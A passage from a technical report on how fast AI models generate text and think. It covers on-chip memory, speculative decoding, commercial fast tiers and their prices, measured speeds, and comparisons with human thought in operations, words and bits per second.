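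Erdil replied to the objections about speed that time per token means little without considering quality. GPT-4 took longer per token than its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5, and a program that picks words at random could be faster than either. That is a good reason not to rank minds by tokens per second, but it doesn't lower a given model's maximum speed.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

GPUs keep a model's weights in memory chips mounted beside the processor. The processor itself contains a small amount of much faster memory, called SRAM, and some companies design chips that hold the whole model there. According to Erdil, chips from the company Groq read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100. Yet Groq's service was only two to three times faster than the best NVIDIA-based one in 2024. This fits Erdil's simple model, in which the shortest possible time per token falls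 with the cube root of bandwidth, because communication delays become a growing share of the total. Under that model, 24 times the bandwidth allows generation to be about 2.9 times faster.

The main drawback is limited memory capacity. A Groq chip of that generation held about 230 megabytes, so even a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight would fill about 300 of them. Davies and colleagues model a chip with 512 megabytes and a wafer-scale one, made from an entire disc of silicon, with 11 gigabytes. Llama 3 405B at one byte per weight would still need about 800 of the chips or 37 of the wafers. Groq fits a model by dividing its layers among groups of chips and passing each token from one group to the next, but each token still has to go through every layer in turn.

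Davies and colleagues expect machines with on-chip memory, wafer-scale chips or memory stacked on the processor to generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for each user, even with texts of 128,000 tokens. These speeds are calculated limits for idealised machines. The team concludes that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to the models or to how they generate text, as well as better hardware.

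### Reading less and passing through fewer layers

A model with fewer active weights is faster on any hardware. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, the eight illustrative chips from earlier would need 6.2 milliseconds to read all the weights, but only 0.27 milliseconds to read the active ones. The time saved is greatest for a single user, because a batch uses more experts and the chips must then read more weights.

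Storing each weight in fewer bits has a similar effect. In Erdil's model, cutting the weights of Llama 3 70B from 16 bits to 8 raises its speed at a good compromise from 83 to 99 tokens per second, and cutting them to 4 bits raises it to 122. Each step halves the amount of weight data read but leaves the number of exchanges unchanged, so the speed rises by only about a fifth.

Removing layers reduces both. Erdil finds that depth slows a model down more than width does, because chips can split the work of a wide layer but must process layers one at a time. Some designs, such as Google's PaLM, run the two halves of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges. In the illustrative case, that would raise the ceiling from 280 to 390 tokens per second. Gwern suggests going further by merging several layers into one wide layer or building the trained weights permanently into a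 chip's circuits.

Larger models usually have more layers as well as more weights. From this, Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the speed of a model without experts is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's best times for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest is 68 times the size of the smallest and takes 8 times as long per token, as the rule predicts. A model one hundredth the size would therefore generate tokens only about ten times faster, and its output would probably be much worse.

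### Several tokens from one pass

All these methods shorten the forward pass. Speculative decoding instead gets more than one token out of each pass. A small, fast model, called the drafter, predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt, because the tokens are already there. This uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory.

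Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. The drafter proposes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model calculates, in one pass, how probable it would have found each of them.
3. It accepts a token outright if it finds the token at least as probable as the drafter did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. If the drafter gave a word a 60% chance and the large model gives it 30%, the word survives half the time.
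4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and chooses a replacement from a corrected distribution. If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token of its own.

The correction makes the final text follow exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself. Unlike switching to a smaller model, speculative decoding can therefore increase speed without reducing quality.

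If each guess has the same, independent chance α of acceptance, then

expected tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four guesses, this gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. The pass always yields one token from the large model. The first guess adds 0.8 on average, the second adds 0.64 because it counts only if the first is also accepted, and the third and fourth add 0.51 and 0.41.

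An acceptance rate of 0.8 may be optimistic. Erdil found rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, but *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of 0.54 when a model with 1 billion weights drafted for one with 7 billion. At that rate, four guesses yield 2.1 tokens per pass. Acceptance was highest for chat, at 0.57, and lowest for mathematics, at 0.52. The difference is small, but it suggests that speculative decoding may help least where the next token is hard to guess, which could include the hardest steps of an argument.

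Drafting also takes time. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of a related method called multi-token prediction, notes that the technique pays off only if the accepted tokens save more time than the guesses cost. Suppose the large model takes 3.56 milliseconds per pass, as in the illustrative case, and the drafter makes four guesses:

| Acceptance rate | Time per guess | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
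| No drafting | | 280 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 ms | 705 |
| 0.54 | 0.3 ms | 435 |
| 0.54 | 1 ms | 275 |

In the last case, the operator would do better without a drafter. The method is usually worthwhile for larger models. Erdil calculates that using Llama 3 8B as the drafter, with an acceptance rate of 0.8, would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token.

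Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the model discards every guess after the first wrong one. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, even an endless draft would yield five tokens per pass on average. At 0.95 the limit would be 20, so raising the acceptance rate helps more than lengthening the draft.

Diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right, at least within a block. They start with a block of blank or scrambled positions and revise them all together over several passes. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of passes instead of the length of the text. A model that completes 256 tokens in 32 passes averages eight tokens per pass. But tokens chosen in the same pass can't depend on each other, so a model that gives similar probabilities to "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" might write "San Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but also reduce the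 time saved.

*Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) combines the two methods by using a diffusion model as the drafter. The diffusion model proposes a whole block, and an ordinary model checks the block in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first mistake. Errors like "San Angeles" then slow generation without lowering its quality. But the ordinary model still has to read its weights and run through all its layers for every block, and it has to finish checking one block before the next can begin.

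## Measured speeds of large models and the price of speed

Davies and colleagues calculated that the best specialised hardware could give each user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second. The leading commercial models of 2026 were far slower at their ordinary price, mostly producing 45 to 130 tokens per second. Their developers also sold faster versions of the service at higher prices.

### One model at three speeds

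In the summer of 2026, OpenAI offered its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at three speeds. Standard was the default, and Fast generated tokens up to 2.5 times faster, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Fast mode*. In August the company added Ultrafast for a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its top speed as 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times Standard. These figures imply about 54 tokens per second for Standard and at most 134 for Fast. At these speeds, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take 187 seconds on Standard, 75 on Fast and 13 on Ultrafast.

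Ultrafast runs on wafer-scale chips from Cerebras, which keep the weights in on-chip memory and so avoid most of the delay of fetching them. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, and the layers of large models are spread over several wafers, according to Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 wafers for the weights alone.

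Both companies present Ultrafast as the same model with the same intelligence. If they are right, speed is a property of a deployment, meaning a model and the hardware and software that serve it. How fast GPT-5.6 Sol thinks therefore depends on the tier, and a ranking of AI systems by serial speed would have to list it three times, once for each tier.

A model's design still affects how fast a deployment can run. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary written when Sol was announced, notes that Cerebras did not offer Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, and speculates that OpenAI designed Sol around the memory limits of Cerebras chips. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI signed a large deal with Cerebras in January 2026 and reportedly finished the first stage of Sol's training in March. Two months is very little time to design and train a large model, though the engineers may have known about the deal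 well before it was signed.

### Fourteen times the tokens, 5.6 times the work

On July 31, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Ultrafast on GDP-Val, the test of economically valuable work described earlier, to measure how much sooner Ultrafast finishes a job. Both runs used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a medium reasoning setting. Er reports that Ultrafast completed the work 5.6 times faster "with no quality degradation". This is a vendor's result, since Cerebras sells the hardware, but the test isolates the effect of the deployment because it compares the same model in the same agent at the same setting.

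If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 11.5% of the original time did not get any faster:

1 / (0.115 + 0.885/14) ≈ 5.6

An agent could spend that time running programs, opening files or waiting for the network. That time's share of the total rises to about 65% once token generation is 14 times faster. Doubling the generation speed again would raise the overall speedup only from 5.6 to 6.8 times, and instant generation would raise it to 8.7 times.

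The unaccelerated share is probably lower than 11.5%, because 14 times the Standard speed is Ultrafast's maximum. If Ultrafast averaged 10 times the Standard speed during the test, the share was 8.7%. If it averaged 5.6 times, token generation took almost all the time. Without the average speed, the test doesn't show whether the job involved a lot of waiting or the service rarely reached its top speed.

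Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) reports that waiting for tools, storage, networks and ordinary processors often determines how fast an agent works.

Cerebras also compared Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, 7 times as long. Er describes their accuracy as comparable.

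This result is much weaker evidence about the effect of fast hardware, because it compares two products that differ in almost every way. Sol worked in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both used a setting called "xhigh", but the two companies' settings may not produce the same amount of thinking.

Er also says that Ultrafast's output speed is 11 times that of Fable 5, so its advantage in total exam time was smaller than its advantage in output speed. If both systems answered one question at a time and spent all their time writing tokens, this gap would mean that Sol wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens as Fable 5. If they wrote the same number, the gap came from waiting or from Ultrafast running below its top speed. The total times are consistent with either explanation.

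### What faster tokens cost

In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for its Opus models that produced 2.5 times as many tokens per second for a surcharge, according to Journal du Net. In March, OpenAI gave Codex a fast mode that made GPT-5.4 run 1.5 times faster. By the summer, *The Sol Also Rises* put the fast modes at roughly 150 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.8 and 100 for Codex.

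OpenAI charges more for faster output. Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice the Standard rate, which comes to $40 per million output tokens at promotional pricing. OpenAI gave no public price for the August preview of Ultrafast, but began selling it for two newer models at the end of September. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, at $300 per million output tokens. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026), gives Astra's ordinary price as $50. It also reports that Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol, the middle model in the range, reaches 350 tokens per second at six times the Standard price.

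| Service | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to 134 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | about 50 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | $300 |

OpenAI claims that Ultrafast is up to six times faster than Standard in the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model, and up to eight times faster in Codex. The figure for Astra on Standard follows from the API claim. The services that went on general sale in September were less than half as fast as the August preview, though they ran different models from the preview.

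These prices imply a cost for each hour of waiting saved. For a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, Fast mode on GPT-5.6 Sol costs 20 cents more than Standard and saves up to 112 seconds, or about $6 per hour saved. Ultrafast on Astra costs $2.50 more and saves up to 167 seconds, or about $54 per hour. These figures exclude input tokens, for which Ultrafast also charges six times as much, so an agent that reads many long files would cost considerably more to run. An engineer trying to end an outage would probably consider the price low, but someone who leaves a job running overnight would gain nothing from the extra speed.

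Steinhardt's square rule suggests that speed should cost less than OpenAI charges. If prices rose in proportion to the throughput an operator gives up, twice the price would buy four times the speed, and six times the price would buy 36 times the speed. OpenAI's customers get at most 2.5 times the speed for double the price and, through the API, six times the speed for six times the price. The fixed delays the rule leaves out could explain some of the difference. But prices also depend on how much customers will pay and how much hardware is available, and OpenAI limited access to the preview because it had too little capacity. Prices are therefore weak evidence of how much total output a machine loses when it serves each user faster.

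"Up to" also covers a wide range of actual speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode. That is about 1.5 times the implied Standard speed, well short of 2.5 times. The guarantee applies to the median request in each five-minute period, so half the requests can be slower without breaching it. Fast mode for Astra has no speed guarantee.

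A customer whose traffic grows too quickly may also lose the extra speed. OpenAI advises large users to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic grows faster than that, OpenAI may serve some Fast requests at Standard speed and charge the Standard price for them.

### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, times the public services itself, testing current models every six hours and older ones every 18. It measures output speed as the rate at which one request receives tokens, which corresponds to serial speed. Some sites that republish the figures, including MEO Advisors in *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), call them throughput, but the figures don't show how much a whole machine produces.

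Measured speeds can change over time for a model with the same name. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting at 54 tokens per second around its release in September 2026, and at 45 in November. Heavier use, larger batches or different hardware could each cause such a change.

Reported speeds for Mercury 2, a diffusion language model, differ even more. Its maker, Inception, advertised 1,009 tokens per second in February 2026, but the newsletter AI := Driven (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had measured about 655. By June, MEO Advisors had republished a figure of 1,075 from Artificial Analysis. At that speed, Mercury 2 was three times as fast as the next model on the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358, and almost five times as fast as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222. Revising many tokens in each pass evidently saves time in a commercial service.

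For reasoning models, output speed leaves out most of what a user notices. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, which determine how much it thinks before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures for November 2026:

| Effort level | Output tokens per second | Seconds to first token of the answer | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole test, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
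| Low | 49 | 3 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 46 | 6 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| High | 48 | 37 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Xhigh | 47 | 97 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| Max | 45 | 200 | 19.2 | 54.3 |

The output speeds differ by less than 10%, but a task takes six times as long at the highest level as at the lowest. The delay before the answer begins grows 65-fold, because the model writes its reasoning first. A 500-token answer would take about 13 seconds at the low level and three and a half minutes at the max level. The model scores 43 at the low level and 57 at the max level on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

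For its minutes per task, Artificial Analysis counts only the time the model spends generating tokens. It excludes the delay before the first token and other overheads, so the figure is lower than what Gaikwad calls task completion latency.

A model that generates tokens faster can also finish later if it takes longer to start. According to LMSpeed, a site that also compares older models, GPT-5 generates 110 tokens per second but takes 63 seconds to begin, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates 47 tokens per second and begins after 1.3 seconds. At those speeds, Sonnet would finish a 500-token answer in 12 seconds and GPT-5 in 67. GPT-5 would finish first only if the answer were longer than about 5,100 tokens, or around 3,800 English words.

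### Reaction time in conversation

Spoken conversation leaves very little time to respond. *Ultra Instinct*, a July 2025 essay by a developer at the robot company 1X, estimates that voice assistants of the time took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond after a person stopped speaking. It estimates that natural conversation has 5 to 10 switches per second, or one every 100 to 200 milliseconds. Decisions about where to look or place a hand also happen about 10 times per second. An assistant that reacts more slowly than this can't easily nod along, notice an interruption or open a door for someone at the right moment.

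More tokens per second would only partly close this gap. A model running at 54 tokens per second can write about 10 tokens in 200 milliseconds, and one running at 750 can write 150. But if the first token takes half a second, neither model will have written anything after 200 milliseconds. The essay gives 500 milliseconds as the typical delay before the first token for large models in 2025, and 200 to 400 for smaller ones.

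OpenAI nevertheless includes voice support among the uses for Ultrafast, and faster decoding does help when the model has to reason before it speaks. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning takes more than nine seconds at 54 tokens per second, which is too long a pause for a conversation. At 750 tokens per second it takes two-thirds of a second, about as long as the delays voice assistants already had.

### Comparing speeds across models

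Tokens per second is a fairly good measure for comparing two deployments of the same model, but not two different models. Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so a token from one model may cover more text than a token from another. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a page into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,300. At 100 and 130 tokens per second respectively, both models would write the page in ten seconds.

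Models also use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Argon, Google's newest flagship, at 105 tokens per second in October 2026, almost twice the 54 that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra the month before. Both models scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at around that time. But Argon used 110 million output tokens on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, while Astra used about 60 million. At the measured speeds, generating these tokens one after another would take Argon 291 hours and Astra 309, which reduces Argon's advantage from nearly twofold to about 6%. The comparison is rough because two different trackers measured the speeds, but no plausible error would restore the twofold lead.

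A new model can therefore finish work sooner without writing any faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer, OpenAI estimates from simulated latency that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. It puts Astra's success rate at 72.6% and Sol's at 65.7%. Since the two models' Standard speeds are similar, most of the time saved probably comes from Astra taking fewer steps and writing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its Coding Agent Index. OpenAI replaced Astra in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again promises better results with fewer output tokens.

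Anthropic's releases from the same autumn show how much the two kinds of speed can differ. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 generates output more than 30% faster than Opus 5. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 5.5* reports that one early tester used it to audit and repair 200,000 lines of code in under three hours, while Opus 5 had needed more than 20 hours and 2.5 times as many tokens. The faster output and lower token count would together make the job about 3.3 times faster, but it was at least 6.7 times faster. The additional twofold speedup could come from fewer or shorter tool runs, or from luck, since this was a single job that Anthropic chose to publicise.

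Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, also generates output about 30% faster than its predecessor, but the gain in practice depended on the work. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 30% faster output* reports that runs at the software company Box became 2.4 times faster, while Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, processed tickets only 20% faster.

Speed can distort measurements of quality. On the Agent Duel leaderboard, people compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and their votes determine each model's rating. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an analysis by the blogger micjm, who found that generation speed influenced the votes nearly as much as capability did, mainly because people often voted before the answers were complete.

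Google's Gemini 4 Neon ran at 127 tokens per second and the related Carbon model at 46. Taking Neon's speed into account, micjm projected a rating of 1,066 for it, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,078. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus would win about 52% of contests between the two. O'Shei argues that the close ratings don't show that Neon reasons as well as Opus, and that a fair test would check whether each model had completed its task. A voter who chooses before the slower model has finished can't know whether its answer would have been better.

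## Comparing a model's speed with human thought

Tokens per second is an unreliable measure even between two models, and people don't think in tokens. Comparing a model's thinking speed with a person's therefore requires a measure that applies to both. Writers have compared the components of brains and computers, the amount of computation, words, bits of information, and the time a task takes. Their estimates range from models being slower than people to being 10,000 times faster.

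### Neurons and transistors

A neuron fires at most one or two hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch on and off billions of times. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this difference to estimate how much faster a machine could think. They assume 100 spikes a second for an unusually fast neuron and allow 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. A chip that performs a billion operations a second, one after another, could then do the work of a million spikes, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. They conclude that human-quality thinking "could be emulated 10,000 times faster on a machine", even with modern hardware.

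Critics called this an egregious error. Their main objection, which Erdil had raised in 2024 against comparisons based on clock rates, is that every useful step of a language model takes more than one clock tick. Every useful thought in a brain likewise takes more than one spike. The ratio of the components' speeds equals the ratio of thinking speeds only if the model and the brain need the same number of successive steps for the same thought.

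An engineer's comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for a rough count of the brain's serial steps. Someone who reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds spends about 100 of them sending a signal to a limb and a few more receiving the signal from the eye. At the 1,000 steps a second the engineer assumes, the remaining time allows just under 200 steps in a row. At the book's 100 spikes a second, it allows about 20. A language model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer takes 200 steps to produce one token, and 20 million to produce a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long. Nobody knows whether the token or the whole chain corresponds to a human thought, so the number of steps could cancel the advantage of faster hardware or leave it intact.

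Existing chips also fall short of the 10,000-fold speedup. One critic estimated that an H100 needs about a millisecond, or more than a million clock cycles, for one round of spikes among 7,000 neurons that all connect to each other. This estimate is too high because it is based on multiplying two 7,000-by-7,000 tables of numbers, while a round of spikes only requires multiplying one such table by a list of 7,000 numbers. The chip would then spend most of its time fetching 49 million connection strengths from memory, which takes roughly 33 microseconds at two bytes each and about 3 terabytes per second. The neurons take 10 milliseconds per round, so the chip would be about 300 times as fast.

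Defenders of the book reply that its 1,000 operations are sequential. A neuron may have thousands of connections, but separate circuits can handle them at the same time. Multiplying two numbers takes around eight clock cycles, so 1,000 cycles leave room for a fairly complicated model of what a neuron does. Signals also travel over a million times faster in a wire, at more than half the speed of light, than in the best-insulated nerve fibres, where they travel at about 100 metres per second.

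One defender bases the argument on power instead. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of working material and a brain about 0.01. Chip designers normally use extra power to run circuits faster, so a chip that could run the brain's algorithms would have room to run them much faster. He calls a 10,000-fold speed advantage a reasonable estimate, although his rough figures give 100,000. Another participant answered that the brain is slow because spreading 20 watts over a very large, slow memory is the most efficient design, but that does not show that machines have to be slow.

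These arguments are about what someone could build. Gwern similarly suggests that people who wonder how fast human-level AI could be should think of a virtual-reality headset, which renders a new picture every 10 milliseconds, rather than a chatbot slowly printing its answer. At least one of the book's critics withdrew his objection after the exchange, and a 10,000-fold speedup may well be physically possible. But it is a poor estimate for any machine a company could assemble now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a literal emulation of a human brain would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run up to about five times as fast as the original.

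### Counting operations

Erdil prefers to compare how much computation brains and models perform. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, about the same as one H100, though the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. A rough count gives a similar figure. According to Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second. If each spike counts as one operation at every synapse it reaches, the total is several times 10^14 operations per second. A report by the foundation Open Philanthropy also uses another method, which scales up the computation needed to do the retina's job to the whole brain.

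Erdil estimates that one forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations. A computer with the brain's capacity could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. A model running at 50 tokens per second uses 0.5% to 5% of that capacity, so he concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Even Ultrafast, at 750 tokens per second, would use less computation than a brain if its forward passes were of similar size.

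One reader replied that simulating a brain neuron by neuron may take 10^15 operations, but that another process might produce the same thoughts with far fewer. Erdil accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that somebody might also find a way to get GPT-4's answers with a tenth of the computation, and people would still have good reason to care how much GPT-4 uses today. He added that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation goes into them.

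The reader has the better argument about speed. A person with 10^15 operations per second available takes perhaps half a minute to multiply 47 by 86 in their head, while a pocket calculator with a tiny fraction of that capacity answers at once. Operations per second measure the resources a thinker uses. They may be a fair guide to the quality of its thinking, which is what Erdil mostly wants to include, but not to how long it takes to answer.

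Erdil also suggests comparing the total computation done by humans and by AI systems. Eight billion people at 10^15 operations per second each come to about 8 × 10^24 per second. He thinks that if AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than this, their thinking would be faster than ours in an important sense. This report calls that sense throughput, and a trillion copies of a model could pass the test even if each took a year to write a sentence.

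### Words per minute

People and models both produce language, so their speeds can be compared more directly. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* collects human rates for several activities. The table compares these rates with the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes up to 750 tokens per second on OpenAI's Ultrafast service and about 54 on Standard. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is up to 33,750 words a minute on Ultrafast and about 2,430 on Standard.

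| Human activity | Words per minute | Ultrafast is faster by | Standard is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 211× | 15× |
| Reading | 300 | 112× | 8× |
| Inner speech, in fragments | 380 | 89× | 6× |
| Listening to speeded-up speech | about 400 | 84× | 6× |
| Inner speech, as full sentences | about 4,200 | 8× | 0.6× |

Skilled readers read 250 to 350 words a minute, so Ultrafast is between 96 and 135 times as fast as they are.

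The two rates for inner speech come from the same research. People seem to think in fragments of a few words, at about 380 words a minute. Expanding each fragment into a full sentence gives about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt uses 380 because most of the other figures are close to it, and converts it to 500 tokens a minute. By the higher figure, a person thinks faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on Standard.

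Steinhardt's collaborator Lev McKinney timed the models of 2023 by asking them to count up from one. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate. The fastest model he tested produced 31,809, about 64 times the human rate, but it had only 70 million weights and was much too weak to do a person's work. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was a model five times as fast as human thought, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. By his measure, Standard had passed that median by 2026.

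Steinhardt names two biases that work in opposite directions. The models write finished text or code, which a person would need much longer to produce than thoughts. They are also wordy, so each of their words accomplishes less than a word of human thought. He calls the future system a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human" because it would fail at some things that people find easy.

### Ten bits a second

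Many mental tasks, such as playing a video game or memorising a pack of cards, don't involve words. Researchers can still use information theory to measure their speed in bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the human rate can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second. He and Jieyu Zheng estimate it at about 10 bits per second.

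Their first example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits per second. Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit, because memorizing isn't much faster. A record-holder in blindfold speedcubing studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before he began to turn it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

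| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Tetris, at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten is thus an order of magnitude, and some activities exceed it several times over.

These rates leave out most of what a person's body and brain do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rates count only differences that change the result of the task. Pressing a different key changes the text and counts as information, while pressing the same key harder doesn't. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than these rates, and Zheng and Meister cannot explain the gap. They estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per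 second, as much as the whole person, which is another reason to doubt that the speed of a whole system can be inferred from the speed of one part.

The figure is close to a measure of serial speed. Zheng and Meister report that people who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A person therefore has only one line of deliberate thought, and its speed is also their total output. A data centre's total output differs from its serial speed, and only the serial speed should be compared with one person's thinking.

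The assumptions used for the typist, five characters a word and one bit a character, can also be applied to a model. A token of 0.75 words then carries 3.75 bits, or roughly 4. Ultrafast produces 3,000 bits per second, 300 times the human rate of 10, and Standard produces about 216. Ultrafast is only 67 times as fast as human reading, which runs at 45 bits per second.

Measuring text in bits adds little to the comparison, because the calculation uses the same number of bits per word for the model and the typist. Apart from rounding, the factor of 300 is Ultrafast's 33,750 words a minute divided by the typist's 120. It is higher than the factor of 112 for reading because people type more slowly than they read.

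Zheng and Meister expect machines to outperform people at every task because computing power keeps doubling. They imagine that once the last human driver retires, engineers will redesign roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and people will have to stay off them. Ultrafast already writes at three kilobits per second. But if its first token took half a second to arrive, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 14 metres before the model produced any output.

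### Timing the finished answer

Word and bit rates assume that both sides need about the same amount of text to get a job done. Suppose instead that a person solves a problem in 10 minutes and that a model reaches an equally good answer after writing 100,000 tokens. Then

speed factor = person's time × model's tokens per second / tokens the model needs

At 750 tokens per second, the model finishes in 133 seconds, 4.5 times as fast as the person. At 54 tokens per second, it takes 31 minutes, three times as long as the person.

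At Steinhardt's conversion rate of 500 tokens a minute, the person's ten minutes of thought amount to 5,000 tokens. Ultrafast writes 90 times as fast but needs 20 times as many tokens, so it finishes the problem 4.5 times as fast as the person. It would still be faster than the person on this problem as long as it needed fewer than 450,000 tokens. For Standard, the limit is 32,400.

The problem, the ten minutes and the 100,000 tokens are all invented. The calculation also assumes that the model maintains its maximum speed, never waits for a tool, and succeeds at the first attempt. If half of its attempts succeeded and somebody could recognise a failure instantly, it would need two attempts on average, and the speed factor on Ultrafast would fall to 2.25.

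The measure in bits, applied strictly, gives the same ratio as comparing the time each took. Suppose the solution is one of about a thousand equally likely possibilities, so finding it settles 10 bits. The model's reasoning does not count by itself, because only the final choice affects the result. The model produces 0.075 bits per second and the person 0.017, so the ratio is again 4.5. The factor of 300 comes from counting every token as if it were part of the result.

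Real comparisons also give much smaller speed factors for finished work than for writing. In GDPval, GPT-5 was 90 times faster at drafting but at most 3.56 times faster over the whole job. Lifland and Jurkovic's average factor for the AIs in METR's data was about five. In the Cerebras test, GPT-5.6 Sol took 16 seconds per question on Humanity's Last Exam if it answered them one at a time. Calculating a speed factor from that would require timing a specialist on each question and counting only the questions both answered correctly, because there is no factor for a question the model couldn't solve.

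One reader of Erdil's post claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it "far far faster" than people. Erdil answered that the size of this advantage varies enormously. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but by his estimate a language model at 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist.

He also gave a counterexample from chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, ran on a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers at the time were weaker under normal time limits, and could have matched the best humans only with orders of magnitude more time than those humans needed.

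Another reader could think of no machine that was superhuman at a task but slower than people. The reader added that chess programs are superhuman at every time limit, except possibly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and experts using programs might still beat a program playing alone. This is compatible with Erdil's example, because the home computers of 1997 were not superhuman at normal speeds. The reader may also have found no examples because a program that needs a month to match an afternoon of expert work is unlikely to attract much attention.

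### Calculators and the hardest shared task

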